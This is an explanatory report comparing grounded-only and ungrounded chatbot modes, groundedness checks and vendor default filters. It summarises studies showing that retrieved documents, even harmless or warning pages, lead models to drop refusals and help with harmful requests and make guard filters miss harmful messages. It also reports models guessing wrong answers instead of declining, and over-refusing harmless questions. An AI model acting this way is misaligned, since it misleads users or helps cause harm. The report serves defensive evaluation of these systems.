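Artificial Analysis reports the OpenAI figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two 4% figures on the test's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

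Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium. Longer reasoning may lead a model to give an answer it would otherwise have withheld, though one model isn't enough to establish a pattern. A deployer who raises the effort setting to get better answers should at least check whether the chatbot still declines as often.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. At max effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. A hypothetical model that got 40% right and 12% wrong and declined the rest would give users just as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would be only 20%.

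The hallucination rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and models with similar knowledge can differ greatly. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%.

Models have improved considerably since then. The best net score in the 2025 paper was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models guess more again, because in October Artificial Analysis removed some questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

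Most of the pharmacy's customers ask easier questions than these, so a model would have less reason to guess. The test also doesn't show what a model does when it's given related documents that don't answer the question.

### Answers that documents don't support

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. Documents on the right subject can still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

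The researchers gave models questions from three public collections along with retrieved text, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the text was sufficient to answer each question. In one collection, it was insufficient for 55% of the questions. When the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

Supplying documents also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34% to 31%. Part of this drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model more confident, even if the text doesn't help.

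The models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the text they were given was insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the text supplied one missing fact and they knew the rest, and sometimes the question offered only two possible answers and they picked the right one. A system that declined whenever its documents were insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

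Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgement about the documents with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A small program used both to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and the system declined to answer if the risk was too high. The share of correct answers among the questions it did answer rose by 2–10%. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

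The models in these experiments were not told to use only the documents, so the results show what models tend to do without a strict instruction. The models also date from 2024.

#### A test of strict instructions

*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) tested strict instructions. Foo and Khoo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The team turned official material on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving into 331 questions with answers. They filtered out overlapping questions so that no entry should contain the answer to another. They then asked GPT-4o each question after removing the matching entry from the documents, so the right response was always to decline.

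One prompt required the model to cite its sources and indicate when it found nothing relevant. A stricter prompt required it to use only the documents and decline if they didn't contain the answer. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Documents supplied | Declined | Correct or partly correct | Mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources | None | 6 | 78 | 247 |
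| Cite sources | Five closest entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Use only the documents | All other entries | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Use only the documents | Five closest entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

With the same five entries, the strict prompt reduced the number of mostly incorrect answers from 139 to 87. But GPT-4o still answered 130 of the 331 questions, and two-thirds of those answers were mostly incorrect.

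Supplying every remaining entry produced more wrong answers than supplying only the five closest, perhaps because a larger collection contains more material that could be used to form a plausible answer. A deployer who uploads all its documents could therefore make the chatbot worse at declining to answer.

In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined to answer more often when it had documents, while the models Joren and colleagues tested declined less often with documents. These results are compatible because Joren and colleagues' documents often contained the answer, whereas Foo and colleagues always removed it and told the model to look for it.

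GPT-4o is an old model, and the low guessing rates for Gemini 4 suggest that some current models would do much better. But AA-Omniscience doesn't supply documents, so its results can't confirm this.

#### Training knowledge in grounded-only mode

Copilot Studio agents can mix knowledge from training into their answers even when ungrounded responses are switched off. In a support article about one such agent, Microsoft says this may happen because the model doesn't keep its sources of knowledge apart or because the setting isn't working as intended. Microsoft suggests confirming that the setting is off, looking for recent changes to the documents and watching for subjects that trigger the problem, but none of these steps prevents the model from using what it learned in training.

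Copilot Studio's rule can allow such answers because it requires only that the agent used some source or tool. If the customer's question about the dog retrieves the paracetamol leaflet, the model could add advice about dogs from its training, and the answer might still pass.

### Checking the drafted answer

A groundedness check can catch such additions. Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building on language models, includes one that deployers can adjust. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains how it works. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

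The check needs the user's question, the retrieved text and the drafted answer. It scores the answer separately for grounding, which is whether the retrieved text supports it, and relevance, which is whether it addresses the question. In AWS's example, the source names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan.

| Drafted answer | Grounding | Relevance |
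|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo. | High | High |
| The capital of Japan is London. | Low | High |
| The capital of the UK is London. | High | Low |
| It is raining outside. | Low | Low |

The deployer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for the grounding score and another for the relevance score, and Bedrock blocks any answer that scores below either. The demonstration in AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) uses a grounding threshold of 0.85 and a relevance threshold of 0.5. The source is a bank's list of fees, which gives a late-payment charge for credit cards but no transaction charge. When the user asks about the transaction charge, the model makes one up, and Bedrock blocks the answer because its grounding score is too low.

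Bedrock offers two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and polite phrases. For example, a customer who has taken six paracetamol tablets today might ask how many more are allowed. If the leaflet gives a limit of eight, the answer is two, but the Classic version could lower the score because the leaflet never says "two more". The Standard version allows for reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for those uses.

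The Classic and Standard versions can score the same answer differently, so a threshold that works well in one may not suit the other. Bedrock uses Classic unless the deployer chooses Standard. It also goes back to Classic if the deployer later updates the configuration without naming the version, which could change what the chatbot blocks even though the thresholds stay the same.

The check has other limits:

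- It accepts at most 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 characters of question and 5,000 characters of answer.
- It evaluates all the sources together, so it may not notice that an answer took a number from the wrong leaflet.
- If the chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the user may read an irrelevant answer before the check marks it as irrelevant.
- Like any groundedness check, it can't detect errors in the source.

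#### How often the checks are wrong

AWS wrote in 2024 that its check filters more than 75% of hallucinated responses when a model answers from documents or summarises them. It didn't give the share of good answers that the check blocks, so a deployer can't weigh the errors caught against the good answers lost. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, of which 60 are unsupported. A check that catches 75% of those would stop 45 and let 15 through. If it also blocked 5% of the 940 supported answers, users would lose 47 good answers, slightly more than the number of bad ones it stopped.

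Joren and colleagues provide error rates of both kinds for a related task. They had people label 115 questions by whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them, then compared several automatic methods with the labels. One method, TRUE-NLI, tests whether one text follows from another, which is essentially what a groundedness check does. It was given the correct answer along with the text. The published scores imply that it rejected 17 of the 62 sufficient texts and accepted three of the 53 insufficient ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't given the answer, made four mistakes of each kind.

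TRUE-NLI was therefore fairly safe but would have blocked more than a quarter of well-supported answers. The researchers chose hard cases, and 115 is a small sample, so rates in ordinary use could be quite different. The comparison with Gemini suggests that a general-purpose model can block fewer good answers than an older specialised one, though running a large model on every answer costs more.

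Foo and colleagues checked answers against the web instead of the deployer's documents. They had a version of Gemini with search judge the answers that GPT-4o had given when it should have declined. Gemini accepted 85–89% of the answers that were correct or partly correct, but also 59% of those that were mostly incorrect. The questions were about the detailed rules of one country, for which a search may find many related pages but few that answer the question. A web check might do better on questions about common medicines.

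### When declining is better than guessing

The choice between the two modes depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. In an invented example, suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 1,000 questions and its documents cover 700 of them.

In both modes, the chatbot answers 92% of the covered questions correctly. In grounded-only mode, it declines 270 of the 300 uncovered questions and gets the other 30 wrong. When it may answer without a source, it gets 210 of the 300 right and 70 wrong, and declines 20.

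| | Grounded-only | Ungrounded answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered questions, correct | 644 | 644 |
| Covered questions, wrong | 56 | 56 |
| Uncovered questions, correct | 0 | 210 |
| Uncovered questions, wrong | 30 | 70 |
| Uncovered questions, declined | 270 | 20 |
| **Total correct** | **644** | **854** |
| **Total wrong** | **86** | **126** |
| **Total declined** | **270** | **20** |

Let a correct answer be worth one point, let a wrong answer cost c points, and let declining cost nothing. Grounded-only mode then scores 644 − 86c and the other mode scores 854 − 126c. Grounded-only mode is better when:

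644 − 86c > 854 − 126c

40c > 210

c > 5.25

Allowing ungrounded answers adds 210 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so it does more good than harm unless a wrong answer does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For a question about how to store tablets, that ratio might be two or three. For a question about combining medicines, it could be in the hundreds, and the pharmacy should prefer grounded-only mode.

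Kalai and colleagues use the same reasoning for tests. Of the 250 additional answers, 84% are correct, so their formula gives a penalty of 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25.

#### If declining has a cost

Declining is rarely free. The customer may have to phone the pharmacy, give up or ask a less careful chatbot. If each decline costs d points, grounded-only mode loses 270d and the other mode loses 20d. The condition becomes:

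c > 5.25 + 6.25d

| Cost of declining (d) | Grounded-only is better if c exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 11.5 |

Declining can also help the customer, for example by sending them to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist's help is worth half as much as an immediate correct answer, d is −0.5 and the break-even point falls to about 2.1. A pharmacy with staff ready to take over can therefore let its chatbot decline more often.

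#### What else the result depends on

The share of questions that the documents cover doesn't affect the break-even point if the chatbot does equally well on those questions in both modes, because they then add the same amount to both scores. That condition may not hold in Copilot Studio, which can combine general knowledge with the documents even when the documents contain the answer.

Leaks matter more. If grounded-only mode declined all 300 uncovered questions, it would give 30 fewer wrong answers, and the break-even point would fall from 5.25 to 210 ÷ 70 = 3. A deployer therefore gains less from grounded-only mode when the chatbot more often answers questions it should decline.

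The model's tendency to guess has an even larger effect. In the example, the model can't correctly answer 90 of the uncovered questions and guesses on 70 of them, a hallucination rate of 78%. If it guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59%, but still answered the same 210 questions correctly and declined every uncovered question in grounded-only mode, it would give about 53 wrong answers to the uncovered questions, and the break-even point would be about 4. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4%, it would give fewer than four wrong answers, and the break-even point would be about 58. Rates from a test of expert knowledge may not carry over to a pharmacy, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the setting.

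The example also assumes that every wrong answer does the same harm. A wrong answer in grounded-only mode may cite a leaflet that doesn't support it. People tend to trust cited answers more, so such an answer could do more harm than a wrong answer with no citation.

The most important assumption, that the model knows the answers to most of the uncovered questions, did not hold in the Singapore test. With the same five entries, moving from the strict prompt to the looser one added 16 answers that were at least partly correct and 52 that were mostly incorrect. Strict instructions were therefore better if a wrong answer did more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a correct answer did good (c above about 0.3). For a chatbot that answers questions about local rules, prices or policies, the figures are probably closer to these than to the invented ones.

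## Can grounding make a chatbot less safe?

Grounding can make a chatbot less safe. Some models that refuse a harmful request on their own will answer it once the system adds retrieved text to their input, even if that text is harmless. The effect is large in many small models and slight in some commercial ones. It comes mainly from text on the same subject as the request, especially if the text contains the answer. Harmful passages can also make a model refuse a harmless question, and documents can change what a harm filter blocks. Grounding therefore doesn't replace moderation, and a moderation level that works well without documents may become less effective when they are added.

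### Harmful answers with and without documents

One might expect grounding to make a chatbot safer, since a pharmacy that restricts its chatbot to its own leaflets, for example, has approved every text the model receives. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this idea in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A filter called Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

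The researchers also had two models check the paragraphs for harmful content. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs was harmful. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
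| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents had the strongest effect, but they were rare. About 82% of the unsafe answers that Llama-3-8B gave with documents came after harmless documents, so removing the harmful ones would have prevented only a minority of those answers.

Gemma-7B appeared safer when given harmless documents mostly because it was bad at using them. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers.

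Some of the increase may not matter to a particular deployer. The 16 categories of harm included tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. An and colleagues point out that answering a legal question may be acceptable if the documents are statutes. But the problem went well beyond professional advice, since Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in only seven categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

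The experiment also comes close to testing the grounding setting. In one version, the models were told to use only the documents, and in another they could also use their own knowledge. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both. Instructions are weaker than a product setting that blocks answers without a source, but this result gives little reason to expect grounded-only mode to prevent harmful answers when the search finds something relevant.

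### When the model chooses whether to search

The models in that test received documents with every question. A search agent chooses whether to search and what to look for. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, built such agents from GPT-4o-mini and four small open models. One kind searched Wikipedia and two searched the web.

The table gives average refusal rates for the five models, calculated from the published figures. The harmful prompts come from XSTest and from SafeArena, a collection of harmful tasks for web agents. Each range covers the two web agents.

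| | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia search | 80% | 63% |
| Web search | 78–83% | 60–61% |
| Web search with safety instructions | 86–87% | 70–75% |

The safety instructions required the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On average, they restored between a third and two-thirds of the lost refusals. Llama's refusal rate on SafeArena returned to its original 82% with one of the web agents, but GPT-4o-mini's rate on XSTest with Wikipedia fell further, from 85% to 76%.

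Yu and colleagues also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, altered to remove their refusals. They conclude that search can bring an ordinary model's refusal rate close to that of an uncensored one. Mistral's results on SafeArena support this, with the web agents refusing 47–57% of prompts and the uncensored model refusing 46%. But Qwen's web agents refused 67–72%, far more than the 10% its uncensored version refused.

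A model that stops refusing may still answer safely, for example by explaining the law. On XSTest, the average safety score fell from 4.9 to 4.5 out of 5 with Wikipedia search, a smaller change than the drop in refusals suggests. Search also made the models' answers more stereotyped. On one test of social bias, where a lower score means more stereotyping, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.3 out of 5 without search and 3.1–3.5 with it.

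One retrieved document was enough to reduce refusals, and ten documents at each of several steps reduced them only slightly more. Improving the search so that it found about 50% of the relevant documents instead of 17% often raised safety slightly, but safety stayed below the level without search.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared plain retrieval, which searches for every request, with a search agent, which can skip the search. The table shows what share of 313 harmful requests received harmful answers, according to an automatic judge.

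| Model | No documents | Plain retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The pharmacy's chatbot searches its sources before it drafts an answer, so it is closer to plain retrieval than to a search agent, and plain retrieval did worse for all three Qwen models. The largest Qwen model was no more harmful as a search agent than without documents, so the ability to search doesn't always weaken refusals. *COMPASS* (2026) also reports that both designs made models more useful but much less safe.

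Training a model to answer more questions correctly can further reduce its safety. When Zhan and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B agent only for correct answers, it searched more often and its share of harmful answers rose from 27.3% to 36.3%. Training it for both accuracy and safety reduced the share to 0.2% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. Search therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but this fix is available only to people who can train the model.

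### Which documents weaken refusals

In a real system, retrieved documents vary in relevance, length and content all at once. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) instead chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put each one to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing at least part of the answer, with related documents that lacked the answer, and with random documents on safe subjects such as gardening.

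The table shows how often each model's response contained the harmful information that the researchers were looking for.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
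| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Harmful responses, as classified by a separate set of automatic judges, were also most common when a document contained the answer and least common when the documents were random. With related documents, harm stayed near or below its original level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral and rose slightly for Phi.

Qwen was the exception. Related documents made its responses much more harmful, even though they rarely contained the specific information in the table. In one case, Qwen refused a request when it had no documents. When it was given related documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the information but supplied instructions anyway, apparently from its training.

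Random documents made the models safest partly because their instructions limited them to the documents, so they declined for lack of information. This safety could disappear as soon as someone uploads a document that contains the answer. Declining for lack of information may also be less helpful than refusing because a request is dangerous. A model that refuses may explain the danger and suggest where to get help, whereas one that declines may only list what its documents cover. It would be a poor reply to tell a pharmacy customer who is thinking about an overdose only that the leaflets don't cover the question.

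#### Pages that warn against the act

Deployers might assume that a page warning against something dangerous is safe to retrieve. For *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 web pages related to 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each page on a scale from strongly opposing the act to directly helping with it. They then told eight open models to open a page and use its content to carry out the request. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance.

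| Page the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Related and opposed to the act | 2.25 |
| Related and neutral | 2.71 |
| Related and helpful for the act | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the act raised the average score by 25%. Scores rose for seven of the eight models, though the increase was statistically reliable for only five. Unrelated pages had almost no effect.

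The increase was usually smaller in commercial models. With opposing pages, scores rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The first three refused nearly everything without a page, so their scores stayed close to 1 even after the increase.

Opposing and helpful pages also differ in length, source and vocabulary, so whether a page opposes the act may not explain the whole difference in their effects. The comparison between related and unrelated pages is more convincing because the gap is so large.

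### Why harmless text might have this effect

Nawal and colleagues found that many of the harmful details in responses to opposing pages came from the model rather than the pages. When they hid the words specific to the subject but kept the warnings, the models went back to refusing. A warning about a dangerous act has to mention the act, and the mention seems to be enough to bring out related knowledge from training.

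An and colleagues saw the same thing in their sample of unsafe answers, and they also saw models use harmless information in harmful ways. For example, one model turned a document about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial.

They suspect the cause is how companies train models to refuse. Most of that training uses requests without documents, so a model that has learned to refuse a question on its own may treat the same question as a summarising task when five paragraphs come with it. This would explain why one document can be enough. It would explain why random documents have so little effect only if the text also has to be relevant for the model to treat the request this way.

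Harm may also depend on when the model opens the page. The average harm score was 2.66 when the model opened the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it opened the page before receiving the request. Nawal and colleagues call this "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a task it has already started. The difference is modest, and it was reversed for DeepSeek-V3.

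Adding documents doesn't weaken every defence. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that got past Llama-3-8B's refusals, and most of the strings stopped working once documents were added. Prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in web pages, is a separate danger from the effect of ordinary text.

### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most models less safe, and Nawal and colleagues found the same even for pages with warnings. But in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, related documents had little effect on harm in four of the five models.

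The choice of models explains part of this. For the three models in both 2026 studies, the results with opposing pages are similar to those with related documents. Qwen2.5-7B became much more harmful in both studies. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 with opposing pages, and Gemma-3-12B's fell slightly. But all three models' scores rose with neutral pages, so the studies still differ somewhat.

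The types of request tested may explain more. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used factual questions and left out requests to write harmful content. A model may have to decline a factual question if it lacks the answer, but it can write a misleading speech without knowing any particular fact, and a related document can supply material. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also checked that the related documents didn't contain the answers. Some of the "harmless" paragraphs in the 2025 study may have contained useful details that its two judges missed.

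The instructions also differed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* told the models to use only the documents, which encourages them to decline when the answer is missing, while Nawal and colleagues told them to carry out the request based on the page, which encourages them to comply. Neither instruction quite matches how a customer would use the pharmacy's chatbot.

Automatic judges are another source of disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges and called a response harmful if at least two flagged it. One judge, ShieldGemma, flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while another, WildGuard, flagged 16.2%. The judges mostly agreed on which conditions were safer, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

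Most of the evidence comes from small open models, which researchers can download and run freely. Sending harmful questions to a commercial model may break its terms of service, so *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes no commercial models. Larger models can also become less safe. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers about three times as often with harmless documents as without documents, and Yu and colleagues found some loss of safety in Gemma models of every size they tested. But the small effects in Claude suggest that good safety training can still work when a model uses retrieved documents. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of Beam, a newer model, reports that search only slightly reduced how often the model refused or redirected harmful requests. Applying the worst figures here to the leading models of late 2026 would be a mistake.

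### When documents make a model refuse a harmless question

Retrieved text can also cause the opposite error, making a chatbot refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a test called RAGRefuse that pairs questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. For example, a question about how to assess chest pain comes with two useful passages and one about forging a medical certificate.

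Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. It refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

The 53.4% probably overstates the problem. The models were instructed to use only the passages, and the judge counted it as a refusal when a model replied that the question couldn't be answered. When every passage is harmful, none of them answers the harmless question, so the model should decline. Qwen's rate may be low because it ignored the instructions and answered from its training.

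The researchers also adjusted Llama's internal activity while it was writing, which cut its refusal rate on harmless questions to 4.3%. Most deployers can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internals. They can more easily keep irrelevant harmful text out of the search results. A pharmacy's leaflets are much milder than the passages in RAGRefuse, but a question about storing tablets could still retrieve a section on fatal overdoses, and a cautious model might then refuse to answer.

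### What documents do to a harm filter

Many harm filters are language models, so documents can affect them too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as filters: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models. Each filter classified a user's message first on its own, then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. A consistent filter would classify the message the same way both times.

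| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed | 10.9% | About 14% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |

The passages made the filters more likely to call a message safe. As a result, the filters missed more harmful messages but raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones, much as if someone had lowered the moderation level. The harmless messages came from tests designed to trigger false alarms, so the benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary customers. Llama Guard 4 was the least consistent on harmful messages, where the passages changed 24% of its verdicts, mostly for the worse.

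Filters that checked the model's answers changed 8.4% of their verdicts when they could see the documents. The researchers read 150 of these changes and judged 64% to be new mistakes. Telling the filters to ignore the documents made them more consistent, but for four of the five filters, mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining changes on users' messages.

This problem arises only if the filter receives the documents. In the pharmacy example, the first harm check runs before the search, so the leaflets can't affect it. They could affect the second check if the system sends them to the filter with the answer. Leaving them out avoids the problem but also removes context that the filter might need to tell a safety warning from harmful advice.

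#### Filtering the documents

Another approach is to filter the documents before the model reads them. Nawal and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 3, which flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it. The filter did better when it was given the request and the page together, stopping 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But it seems to have relied mostly on the wording of the request, because it stopped only 35.0% of the same pages when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page.

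In the *SafeSearch* tests, removing harmful documents reduced the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent's share of harmful answers from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set of requests. Blocking harmful searches reduced it to 30.5%. These small gains fit the finding that the agent gives most of its unsafe answers after retrieving harmless documents.

Checking the finished answer helped much more. In the main experiment by Nawal and colleagues, 47.1% of unfiltered responses scored at least 3 for harm when the model had opened a related page, compared with 28.7% without a page. When Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, the rates fell to 5.1% and 3.6%. But the filter's false-positive rate was 21–25%, which would be far too high for most customer-service chatbots.

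### How the two settings work together

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it. The number of such answers is therefore:

harmful answers shown = harmful requests × share the model answers harmfully × share the filter misses

Retrieved documents can raise both shares. The results for GPT-4o imply that 3.6% of its answers to harmful questions were unsafe without documents and about 12.8% were unsafe with them. Suppose a chatbot with these rates receives 1,000 harmful requests and its filter misses 25% of harmful answers (an invented figure).

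| | Harmful answers written | Filter misses | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 36 | 25% | 9 |
| Documents, same filter performance | 128 | 25% | 32 |
| Documents, filter also affected | 128 | 32% | 41 |

To bring the number back down to nine, the filter would have to miss only 7% of harmful answers. A stricter moderation level might achieve this, but it would also block more harmless answers. A model that still refuses harmful requests when it has documents avoids that trade-off, so deployers have good reason to compare models with the documents in place. In the tests by An and colleagues, the safest models without documents were mostly the safest with them, but Qwen2.5-7B was an exception.

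A groundedness check can't replace a harm filter, because it would pass a harmful answer copied from a document. It might catch harmful details that the model adds from its training, because the documents don't support them, but none of these studies tested this. They also didn't test a finished product such as Copilot Studio with its own filters switched on.

The safety of a grounded chatbot also depends on which subjects its documents cover. If someone asks the pharmacy's chatbot about making a weapon, a search of the leaflets finds nothing useful, and a chatbot in grounded-only mode will probably decline. But the leaflets discuss overdoses in detail. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when a document contained the information, though the other three models remained fairly safe. Grounding therefore protects the pharmacy least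 when customers ask about medicines, which they do more than they ask about anything else.

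## Why do vendors ship different defaults?

Google leaves the harm filter off for its newer Gemini models, while Microsoft keeps its filters on and requires customers to get approval before removing them. Google says its models are safe enough without the filter. But Microsoft also sells models that refuse most harmful requests, so model safety alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Microsoft sets one default for models from several companies, some riskier than others. Microsoft is much less strict about grounding than about harmful content. A new Copilot Studio chatbot can apparently search the whole web and answer without a source.

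### Defaults in 2026

| Product | Setting | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Moderation level | High | April 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Harm filter | Blocks medium and high severity | June 2026 |
| Gemini API (Google's programming interface) | Harm filter | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | October 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Harm filter | On at the start of each conversation | Undated |
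| Amazon Bedrock | Groundedness check | Off until the deployer adds it | Undated |
| Microsoft Foundry | Groundedness check | Not among the default checks | June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio | Ungrounded answers | Apparently allowed | June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio | Web Search | On, in one user's test | June 2026 |
| Microsoft's Agent Builder | "Only use specified sources" | Off | Undated |

Microsoft sets Copilot Studio's default moderation one step below the strictest level. Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot Studio and Foundry don't use a common scale, so it isn't clear which product's default blocks more.

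According to Microsoft, any Foundry customer can choose the loosest threshold, but only approved customers can turn the harm filter off. A Foundry agent inherits its model's settings, including any earlier changes to Microsoft's defaults, unless the deployer assigns it different ones.

In Copilot Chat, only users chosen by an administrator see the switch that turns off the protection. Microsoft keeps the default filters on for agents, so a pharmacist who turned off the protection in Copilot Chat would not change what the pharmacy's agents block.

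The evidence on whether Copilot Studio allows ungrounded answers by default is indirect. Keima described leaving the setting on, and Microsoft's training exercise *Generative Answers* has learners turn off "the default AI knowledge". But Microsoft also writes that deployers "can turn on" general knowledge, which suggests that it is sometimes off by default. The default may depend on when or how someone created the agent.

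Kema (2026), in *[Copilot Studio] I tried answer based on files in Knowledge*, found that Web Search was already on in a newly created agent. The agent's only document described three fictional companies, but its search also returned real companies' financial reports as possible sources.

Google's documentation isn't entirely consistent either. It lists Off as the default on Google's cloud platform from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a code sample in the same guide still labels "block medium and above" as the default. A deployer who read only the sample might think the filter was on.

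Google also restricts a similar option called "Block none", which lets everything through but still returns harm scores. With the filter fully off, the deployer gets no scores and so has no record of what the filter would have caught.

### How the defaults changed

In July 2024, Google by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in every category. It described this setting as a baseline for most uses and advised developers to change it only if their application consistently required a different one. By October 2026, Google had adopted the opposite default and was giving developers almost the same advice about it.

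The change began before Gemini 2.5. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that two new versions of Gemini 1.5 would come without the filters applied. In November 2025, Google's guide listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the rest, although a passage earlier in the guide still described medium blocking as the general rule.

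Microsoft kept its default protections and added more during roughly the period in which Google removed one. In about 2024, Microsoft already blocked medium- and high-severity content by default, but it left the checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material off. By June 2026, it had added those checks to the default for text models.

Microsoft may have made it a little easier to apply to turn the filters off. In 2024 only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. Its current instructions link to an application form without mentioning that restriction.

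Microsoft loosened its defaults for web search. Microsoft's *Copilot responses improved with web content* (2024) reports that the web setting for individual users of Microsoft 365 Copilot changed from off to on in March 2024, unless an administrator had intervened. The setting for whole organisations was already on. Microsoft says users can now search the web without doing anything first if their organisation allows it.

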